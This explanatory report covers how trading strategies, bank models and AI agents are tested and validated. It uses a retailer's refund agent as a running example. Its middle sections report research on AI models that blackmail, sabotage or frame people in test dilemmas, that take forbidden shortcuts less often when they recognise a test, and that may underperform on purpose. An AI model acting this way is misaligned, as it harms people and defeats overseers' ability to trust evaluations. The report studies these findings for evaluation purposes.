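Investors start by testing a strategy across market regimes, which are periods when prices behave in similar ways, such as a calm rise or a recession. If a strategy made all its money while interest rates were falling, its backtest provides no evidence of how it would perform when rates rise. But history contains few regimes. The 40 years to 2020 provide about 10,000 daily returns for US shares but only six US recessions. An analyst can also make a weak strategy look robust by choosing the boundaries between regimes after seeing the returns.

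A stress test estimates how much a portfolio would lose in a particular bad event, however unlikely. Historical stress tests apply the price changes of a real crisis to today's holdings. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6%. If a fund held $100 million of these shares and had borrowed $80 million to buy them, a repeat would leave it with $77.4 million of shares, less than it owed. Hypothetical stress tests use an invented event. For its 2025 test of large banks, the US Federal Reserve assumed that unemployment would reach 10% and house prices would fall by a third.

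A reverse stress test starts from a failure and works back to possible causes. The fund's managers would ask what could wipe out the $20 million that belongs to their investors. A 20% fall in share prices would do it. So might a 10% fall, if the lender then demanded its money back and the fund had to sell in a hurry. British regulators began requiring banks to run reverse stress tests after the 2008 financial crisis. The method can identify dangers that are missing from the price history, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

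The Swiss franc shows how badly past data can mislead. From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank promised to keep the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. During 2014 the euro stayed between about 1.20 and 1.24 francs and rarely moved by even half a percent in a day. A risk model fitted to those prices would have rated a bet on the euro against the franc as very safe, and many traders borrowed heavily to make it. On 15 January 2015 the bank dropped its promise without warning, and within minutes a euro was worth less than one franc. Customers of the currency broker FXCM lost more than they had deposited and owed it about $225 million, and the broker needed an emergency loan. More data from the same three years wouldn't have helped, because the bank was keeping the euro above 1.20 francs throughout. A trader who imagined a ruinous loss and asked what could cause it would have considered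 fairly quickly that the bank might stop.

The retailer can use the same methods. For a historical test, it could replay the tickets from a week when it recalled a faulty kettle. For a hypothetical one, it could write tasks in which hundreds of customers repeat the same false rumour about a free refund. A reverse test might start from a loss of $50,000 in one night, which would take 500 wrongful refunds of $100 each. Fraudsters could share a story that works, a software fault could mark every parcel as lost, or the agent could keep repeating a payment after wrongly registering it as failed. The $100 limit wouldn't prevent any of these, but a limit on total payments per night would cap the loss in all three cases, though it would also delay some honest refunds.

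### How far agents get on longer tasks

Much of the evidence on how agents cope with harder work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures an agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its staff first estimate how long a human expert takes on each task, then fit a logistic curve to the agent's results. In simplified form, the curve is

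chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The update also added much longer tasks to METR's suite. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the newest models can finish some tasks that take a person about a working week.

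An agent with a long horizon can still be unreliable on much shorter tasks. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success but only about one hour at 80%. These figures imply that b is about 0.53, and on that curve the model would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about nine seconds or less. The nine-second figure is an extrapolation from a rough fit, and METR didn't design the curve for such high success rates. But it shows that a retailer that needs 99% of its refunds to be right can learn little from a 50% horizon. Repeated attempts at the same task reveal the same weakness, as when the coding agent solved far fewer tasks on every attempt than on at least one.

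The growth trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from about 6 to 33 hours.

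Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's (2026) suite take people eight hours or more, so estimates for the longest tasks were based on little data.

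### Work that a program can't check

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check. This makes them easier to score but also similar to the tasks on which developers train models, because training by trial and error works best when a program can check the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

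METR's new suite therefore includes some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal notes that METR has only a few such tasks and had to estimate most of the human times in the new suite, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve.

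Results from real work also fall short of benchmark scores. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that models complete 80% of real tasks only if the tasks take people up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI or nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

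Those ratios are too precise for the data, because Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on a general index of capability. Some real requests may also be impossible, an objection he discusses. If nobody could have completed 15% of the requests, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. But other evidence also suggests that test scores overstate how well agents do real work. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, because of poor code quality and broken project conventions.

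### Training that improves only the test score

Developers can also make a test less informative by training a model on cases that resemble it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using tests that put a model in a fictional ethical dilemma. The model acts as an agent with a strong goal, which it can achieve by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of cases on average. The researchers concluded that the main cause was its safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats. Such training had worked for chatbots but did not carry over well to an agent with tools.

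They then gave the model different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| A similar amount, in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of chats in which the AI advises people on their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

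Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. The model trained on advice chats matched the best test score and also did better on an older version of the audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on similar dilemmas. It almost never used blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

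Unfamiliar training data isn't enough on its own. Before using the advice chats, Anthropic had Claude rewrite the answers to fit the company's written principles. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on lookalike cases risky because it removes the warning sign without removing much of the problem. If the refund developers train their agent on known scams, they should leave out a few types and test on those.

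Models with the same final training can also behave differently in new situations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then on identical examples of good behaviour. The models could end up with different values, depending on the documents. Two agents could therefore do equally well on a familiar test but act differently in conditions it did not include.

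### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose the retailer runs 300 tests and sees no severe errors, such as a refund to a stranger who has taken over a customer's account. If the tests are independent and the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^300. At a rate of 1%, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The retailer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n tests without a severe error, the limit is roughly 3/n.

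| Independent tests without a severe error | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Errors this allows in 10,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

So 300 clean tests are compatible with about 100 severe errors in 10,000 refunds. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the retailer would get a clean result about 74% of the time and could then expect ten severe errors in 10,000 refunds.

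Repeating tasks doesn't give the same protection. If the 300 tests are really 60 tasks run five times each, and the agent nearly always does the same thing on a given task, the retailer has little more than 60 independent tests, and the limit is about 5%. The limit also no longer holds if the developers fix errors and rerun the same tests until they all pass.

Testing where severe errors are most likely can be more efficient. Suppose such errors can happen only when a customer has recently changed their email address or bank details, which is true of 5% of requests. If the retailer draws all 300 tests at random from those requests and sees no errors, the limit of 1% applies to that group. The limit over all requests is then 0.05%, or five errors in 10,000 requests. The lower limit holds only if the other 95% of requests are safe. It also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because a fraudster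 who finds a weakness can send as many requests as they like.

### Models that recognise a test

Given the same prices, a moving-average rule places the same orders whether those prices come from a file or a live market. A language model, however, may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. Researchers call this ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". The model might behave better than usual because it infers that someone is watching, or worse because it infers that the consequences aren't real. It might also fail on purpose to hide an ability.

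*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation was part of an evaluation. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

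Part of this may come from the choice of transcripts. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, so a model that labelled every chat a test would score about 0.6. The study measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or whether recognising a test changes their behaviour.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did otherwise. But in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a large effect from a small experiment with a newer model, using a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut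 in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used only one task. If the result holds more widely, a test that is obvious to the model could understate its cheating nearly fivefold.

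Test awareness appears to be increasing, according to Anthropic's own figures. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its safety audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs of test awareness that were connected to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

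Developers have responded in several ways:

- Some make tests more realistic by taking a real conversation, removing the model's last reply and having the new model write its own. But when Li and colleagues tried this, the rest of the conversation still showed which company's model had written it, even after they replaced several messages.
- Some researchers adjust a model's internal activity so that it acts during a test as it would in real use. This needs access to the inside of the model, which a customer such as the retailer usually doesn't have.
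- Anthropic asks Claude, in the document that sets out its intended character, to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

The retailer could measure the effect by running the same 200 tasks twice, once with realistic details and once with obvious signs of a test, such as a customer named Test User. Comparing the results task by task would show whether those signs change the agent's decisions. If the decisions were the same, the agent might have recognised both versions as tests. Having the agent decide live requests alongside staff would reduce that risk, but only monitoring after release can show how it behaves once its decisions move real money.

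## How do banks validate a model before they use it?

No test covers every condition a model will meet, so besides testing it, banks decide who checks it, what staff may use it for, and what would make them withdraw it. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the main US guide to this work in 2011. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7, remained the main guide until April 2026. Regulators then replaced it with a shorter, looser text, but the older one explains validation more fully.

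In this guidance, a model is any method that uses statistics, economics or similar theory to turn data into numerical estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The word does not mean a language model.

### The life of a bank model

Suppose a bank wants a model that estimates the chance that a new credit card customer will stop paying within a year. The bank first enters the model in its inventory, a list of every model that it uses, is developing or has recently retired. The entry gives the model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid. A version that needs its own validation gets its own entry. One person or team keeps the list for the whole bank, partly because models can share a weakness. If five models use the same unemployment forecast, an error in that forecast will affect all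 five.

The bank then decides how closely to examine the model. Many banks sort their models into tiers by risk. A model used to decide who gets $2 billion of credit would go in the top tier, and one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch would go near the bottom.

The developers write down what the model is for, explain why their data suit that purpose, and look for conditions in which it fails, including extreme ones. If they built the card model from data on people who applied in branches and the bank plans to use it for online applicants, they should point out the difference.

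Next, people who did not build the model validate it. If they find significant faults, the bank should either fix them before using the model or use it only under very tight limits. For the card model, the limits might be a maximum credit line of $5,000 and a ban on using it for business customers. If a product is so new that nobody has the data to validate a model for it, the bank should record this, tell the people who rely on the model, and reduce the possible damage in some other way, such as by lending less.

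After approval, the bank monitors the model and reviews it at least once a year. A major change requires a new validation. When developers adjust a model, the bank should run the old and new versions side by side and compare both with actual outcomes. The new version should replace the old one only if it does better. This test is stricter than the greedy rule that many self-improving agents use, because it relies on outcomes that were not available when either version was built.

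Banks divide responsibility for a model among three groups. The business unit that uses the model owns it and is accountable for its results. A separate control group manages the validation and can restrict the model's use. Internal auditors check that the validation happened on time, that the model inventory is complete, and that the validators were able and willing to report problems, but they don't repeat the validation themselves.

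### What the validators examine

SR 11-7 divides validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

Validators assess a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design makes sense for its purpose. They read the developers' evidence, question the main assumptions and compare the model with alternatives. They also use sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input slightly to see how the output responds. If raising an applicant's income by 1% moves the estimated chance of default from 3% to 9%, the model is unstable. Changing several inputs together can reveal interactions that single changes miss. The refund developers could run a similar test by rewording a customer's message without changing its meaning and checking whether the agent's decision stays the same.

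Ongoing monitoring starts when the model goes into use. Staff check that the data feeding it are still correct and that nobody can alter its code without permission. They compare its estimates with those of other models, although agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if both models use the same data. They also study overrides, the cases in which an employee rejects the model's answer. If loan officers approve some applicants whom the card model would have refused, and those customers repay as reliably as everyone else, the model is probably too strict and the bank should revise it.

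Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the card model gave each of 1,000 customers a 3% chance of default, about 30 should default. If the model is right and customers default independently, the number would fall between about 19 and 41 in 95% of cases, so 50 defaults would call for an investigation. The real range is wider because a recession makes many people default together.

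Banks call one form of outcomes analysis "back-testing", which differs from the backtest of a trading strategy. The bank compares a model's forecasts with real outcomes from a period not used to develop the model. According to the guidance, good results on a hold-out sample are not a substitute for this comparison. For a model that forecasts losses over many years, the bank should also watch for early signs of trouble, because the full test would take too long.

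A bank that buys a model from another company may not be able to see how it works. The bank still has to validate its own use of the model, relying more on sensitivity analysis, comparisons with other models and results from its own customers. It also needs a plan in case the seller withdraws the model. A retailer that builds its agent on another company's language model is in much the same position.

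### Effective challenge

SR 11-7's main principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on competence, incentives and influence.

A validator who lacks expertise has to accept whatever the developers say. Validators need to understand the business as well as the mathematics, because a fault may lie in how the model fits the business. Someone who understands regression but not credit cards might not notice that the data exclude every applicant the bank turned down.

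Validators also need a reason to look for faults. They generally should not have built the model, use it, or have a stake in whether it passes. The guidance recommends basing their pay partly on the quality of their reviews. It also says that a separate department does not guarantee objectivity, so a bank should judge independence by what validators do. Developers may run some of the tests themselves if someone independent reviews the work critically and adds to it.

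A model's users can't replace its validators. They know the model well and will complain if it costs them money, but they are less likely to object to an error that helps them. A trader whose limit depends on a risk estimate has little reason to report that the estimate is too low.

Validators need influence because a bank can ignore a correct finding. They need the authority to challenge developers and to take problems to senior managers, and their own boss needs enough standing to get those problems fixed. The best evidence of influence is a record of cases in which the bank changed a model, or restricted its use, because of what the validators found.

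### The Basel traffic lights

One of the simplest outcomes tests applies to value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a bank could lose on its trading positions. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $50 million, the bank should lose more than that on only one trading day in 100, and each such day is called an exception.

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, published its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* in 1996. Under this framework, supervisors count a model's exceptions over the last 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model should have 2.5 on average. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

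If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions with a correct model is

C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. A correct model therefore leaves the green zone in 10.8% of years. It reaches the red zone about once in 4,000 years.

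Replacing 0.01 with a higher rate shows what happens to a poor model. The following chances come from error rates published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee.

| Share of days the VaR really covers | Average exceptions in 250 days | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
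| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate still lands in the green zone 44% of the time, which is why the Basel Committee rejected a single pass mark. A limit of six exceptions would wrongly fail a correct model, with 99% coverage, only 1.4% of the time, but it would pass a model with 97% coverage 37.5% of the time. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a model with 97% coverage instead of 99% underestimates potential losses by about a fifth.

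The yellow zone lets supervisors respond in proportion to the evidence. They can ask the bank to explain its exceptions, and they normally make it hold more capital, the funding from shareholders that absorbs losses. The current rules on the BIS website use the name amber instead of yellow. Under these rules, a multiplier used to set that capital rises from 1.50 in the green zone, which covers up to four exceptions, to 1.70 at five and 2.00 at ten.

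More data would make the test better at catching bad models. Over 1,000 trading days, with the boundary set in the same way, a model with 98% coverage would stay green only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is about four years, which is a long time to leave a bad model in use, and by then the bank may hold quite different positions.

Counting exceptions also ignores their size. A loss $1 million above the VaR counts the same as one $1 billion above it. The count doesn't show whether the exceptions came in a cluster, which would suggest that the model adjusts too slowly when markets become turbulent. Under SR 11-7, banks should therefore check for clusters and test other loss levels.

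VaR measures the risk of the positions a bank holds at the end of the day, but the bank's actual profit or loss the next day also includes fees and the results of new trades. Steady fee income could hide a poor model by offsetting trading losses. The committee urged banks to run the test on both their actual results and the results they would have had if their positions had stayed the same.

The retailer could use the same arithmetic. If its refund agent is supposed to be right 99% of the time, staff could check 250 random decisions and pass the agent if they find no more than four errors. An agent that was right only 98% of the time would pass 44% of such checks. If staff checked 2,500 decisions and allowed up to 32 errors, the same agent would pass less than 1% of the time.

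### How the London Whale's risk model won approval

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Its chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built positions so large that other traders nicknamed one of its London traders the London Whale. The bank published an investigation in January 2013, and a US Senate subcommittee published its own in March.

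The office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for several days in January 2012. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved an increase in the limit until the end of the month. The office was already working on a new VaR model, because its traders thought the old one overstated their risk. The bank's model review group approved the new model on 30 January. According to the Senate's report, the office's VaR immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and left room for more trading.

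Part of the fall in VaR came from a formula error in one of the model's spreadsheets, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) explains. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, it calculated 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change looked half as large as it was. The new model also differed from the old one in other ways, so the error may not explain the whole drop.

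The model had been validated, but the bank's report described weaknesses in every part of effective challenge. The developer had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more help than he received. The office wanted quick approval, and the report found some evidence that the reviewers hurried and became more willing to overlook problems. They relied on limited back-testing by the office itself. They also knew that employees ran the model by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets. According to the report, the reviewers considered this process "error prone" but still approved the model. The approval included a plan to automate the process, but the office never finished doing so.

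SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months by then. It warns that spreadsheets are prone to model risk, and it recommends tight restrictions on a model with significant unresolved faults. Following it would probably have delayed this approval. Comparing the two models' estimates for the same positions should also have made someone ask why the estimated risk had halved overnight.

Waiting for exceptions would have been slower. If returns were normal, losses would exceed half of a correct 99% VaR on about 12% of days, so five exceptions would take about 41 trading days on average, or until the end of March. By then, according to the Senate's report, the office had roughly tripled its credit positions since the start of the year. The investigators also found that traders had recorded their positions at overly favourable prices, which hid losses, and an outcomes test can't work if the people under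 review can adjust the outcomes.

The Senate counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. Managers often responded by questioning the measure or raising the limit. Even if the VaR model had been correct, they might have argued about the limit again and let the trades continue.

Critics also questioned the independence of the bank's investigation, whose leader, Michael Cavanagh, was a senior JPMorgan executive. Fortune's *JPMorgan's London Whale review inside job* (2013) pointed out that he was promoted in the reshuffle after the losses, and that the report put much of the blame on junior staff or executives who had already left. The report did include some criticism of Dimon, finding that he "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told", according to CFO magazine. IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings* reports that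 the bank's executives blamed "sloppy implementation" for the VaR mistakes and said they had since strengthened the review group and re-examined every VaR model for market risk.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites fifteen years of experience and advances in modelling as reasons for the change.

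The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the basic ideas of SR 11-7, including effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but gives banks much more freedom.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All banks under the two agencies, with less work for simpler ones | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Use before validation | Acceptable if data are lacking, with other controls | Also acceptable for other reasons, such as an urgent business need, with suitable controls |
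| Regular review | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose and circumstances require |
| Simple spreadsheet calculations | No exemption, and a warning about spreadsheets | Outside the definition of a model |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Excluded |

How much effort a model deserves now depends mainly on its materiality, which combines how much business relies on it with how important its purpose is. For an immaterial model, a bank may need to do little more than list it, monitor its performance and notice if it becomes important. JPMorgan's VaR model ran in spreadsheets, but it would still count as a model because it applied statistical theory.

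The agencies also say that the guidance is not enforceable and that they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says more narrowly that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. According to a footnote in the guidance, supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

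Another footnote excludes AI agents from the guidance. It describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to decide what controls these systems need. The guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning. If a bank's agent checked a statistical fraud score before paying a refund, the guidance would apply to the score but not to the agent.

SR 11-7 would not have fitted such an agent well either, because it covered only methods with numerical output, though it said banks should also rigorously control their more qualitative methods. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for public comments on how banks use AI, including agents.

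### British and Canadian rules

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, set out its expectations in SS1/23, a statement that took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate some of their capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying models and ranking their risk; governance; development and use; independent validation; and ways to limit the damage from a model's weaknesses. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for its overall management of model risk. Under SS1/23, a model's output can be qualitative, so the definition of a model could include an agent that approves or refuses a request without giving a number.

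Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, OSFI, published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers more firms than the British statement because it applies to insurers and trust companies as well as banks, whether or not they use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning, and under the guideline riskier models should get more scrutiny. Neither the British nor the Canadian text has an exemption like the American one. For a bank that works in all three countries, the same agent could therefore fall outside the American guidance but meet the definition of a model in Britain and, from May 2027, in Canada.

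SS1/23 and E-23 are also supervisory expectations, not laws. However, neither regulator has promised to overlook a bank that ignores them.

### Does validation make models better?

Critics often complain that validation turns into paperwork. Validators can spend months checking that a document has every required section, and a fixed timetable makes them re-examine harmless models before dangerous ones. US regulators have accepted part of this criticism. In 2025 the OCC told small community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year, and the 2026 guidance extends this flexibility more widely.

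Someone who has never seen a model needs a record of how it works to check it, and without one, a bank may be unable to repair the model after its developer leaves. The London Whale case shows both the value and the limits of documentation. The review group wrote down the model's main weakness before the losses, but nobody made the office fix it.

Research on approved models has found mixed accuracy. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) compared the published VaR figures of Canada's six largest banks with their trading results. Over 7,354 trading days, correct models would have had about 74 exceptions, but the banks had two. All the models would have looked excellent under the traffic lights, although they greatly overstated the risk.

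Other banks have underestimated their risk when it benefited them. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found that banks had more VaR exceptions after their capital had fallen, when a low estimate of risk was most valuable to them. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied German banks that were allowed to set their capital with their own credit models. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, and the loans they covered defaulted more often than loans under the older, simpler rules.

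These studies show that validation and official approval don't remove the effect of a bank's incentives. They can't show whether the models would have been worse without validation, because they include no comparable group of unvalidated models. Banks also rarely publish what their validators find, so outsiders can't count the faulty models that never went into use.

A bank could test its validators more directly by planting known errors in a few models and counting how many the validators find. The retailer could do the same at little cost. Before the real review, it could give the reviewers a copy of the refund agent that skips the identity check for one type of order. If they approved that copy, the retailer would have little reason to trust their approval of the real agent.

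## Who checks AI agents before release, and how independent are they?

US regulators left AI agents out of the guidance that replaced SR 11-7, so an American bank has to decide for itself how to check any agent it wants to use. The agent will usually run on a language model that a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI has already decided to release. Outsiders now examine both the bank's decision and the developer's, but few of these outsiders could stop a release.

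### Why agents strain bank validation

Suppose a bank wants an agent to handle disputed card charges. When a customer writes that a shop charged them twice, the agent reads the account, decides whether the complaint is justified and, if so, returns the money.

A credit model gives the same applicant the same estimate every time, so if a validator changes one input and the estimate moves, that change caused it. An agent may refund a claim on one run and refuse it on the next. If it refunds a certain claim 90% of the time, two identical runs will disagree 18% of the time, so a single changed decision after a rewording is weak evidence that the wording mattered. The validator would need about 200 runs of each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refund rate from 90% to 80%.

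The bank also doesn't control the language model. Validation applies to one version, which the vendor may replace without notice. Even with notice, validation may take up much of the time a model is available. If it takes two months and the vendor retires each model after eight, the bank can use each model for only six months.

A credit model has one purpose, but a bank might use the same language model to settle disputes, summarise loan files and write marketing emails. Validators can judge an agent that settles disputes by how well it does that task, but they have no single task by which to judge the underlying language model. If they examine each use separately, they may miss a fault that would affect every use at once.

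The biggest difference is that an agent acts. A wrong credit estimate does harm only when a person or another program relies on it, which leaves a chance to catch the error. The dispute agent sends the money itself, usually after many smaller steps. If a case takes 20 steps and the agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it will finish only about 82% of cases without an error. Validators therefore have to examine what the agent can do, such as which accounts it can change, as well as how often it decides correctly.

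### The OCC's guide for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, a framework for the examiners who inspect national banks. Following a presidential order from the autumn of 2026, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law calls artificial intelligence, including ordinary customer service chatbots. Most writers on AI use "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than any human.

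Under the framework's main principle, a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify each use by those consequences, by how much it lets the system decide and do (the "transfer of agency"), and by how closely people oversee the system. Technical sophistication matters less than these factors. The OCC points out that a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

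The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists other factors that could affect a use's tier, including whether an action can be reversed, how sensitive the data are, and what the agent is permitted to do. By these criteria, a dispute agent that drafts replies for staff would need fairly light checks. One that can refund up to $100 would need more, and one that can move money between customers' accounts would need the most, even if all three ran on the same language model.

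The OCC distinguishes between a human in the loop, who approves each action before the agent carries it out, and a human on the loop, who watches the agent and can step in. If a bank handles 10,000 disputes a day and each approval takes two minutes, it would need about 42 people working eight-hour shifts to approve them all, so a large bank has a strong reason to prefer a human on the loop for small sums.

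The framework's 16 components include testing and independent challenge. The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how much is at stake, and the OCC says that uses with serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. According to Morrison Foerster, banks may also adapt the usual model risk management principles to systems that change often, give varying outputs or depend on a vendor. With this flexibility, a bank whose vendor updates its model every few months could validate more often, or it could use the updates as an excuse for never doing a full validation.

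Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework contains no enforceable standards and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will probably still prepare answers to the questions they know examiners may ask.

The OCC alone issued the framework, as instructions to its own staff, so it doesn't replace the joint request for information that US regulators promised in April. The OCC plans to revise the framework regularly in response to feedback.

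### Regulators outside the United States

The Bank of England has so far relied mainly on its existing rules, including SS1/23, whose definition of a model can cover an agent. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 75% of firms used AI, but only 2% of the uses were fully autonomous. Almost half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury for their "wait-and-see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests.

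Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed guidelines in November 2025 that explicitly cover AI agents at all types of financial firms. Firms would rate the risk of each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Unlike the OCC, MAS counts technical complexity as a source of risk in itself.

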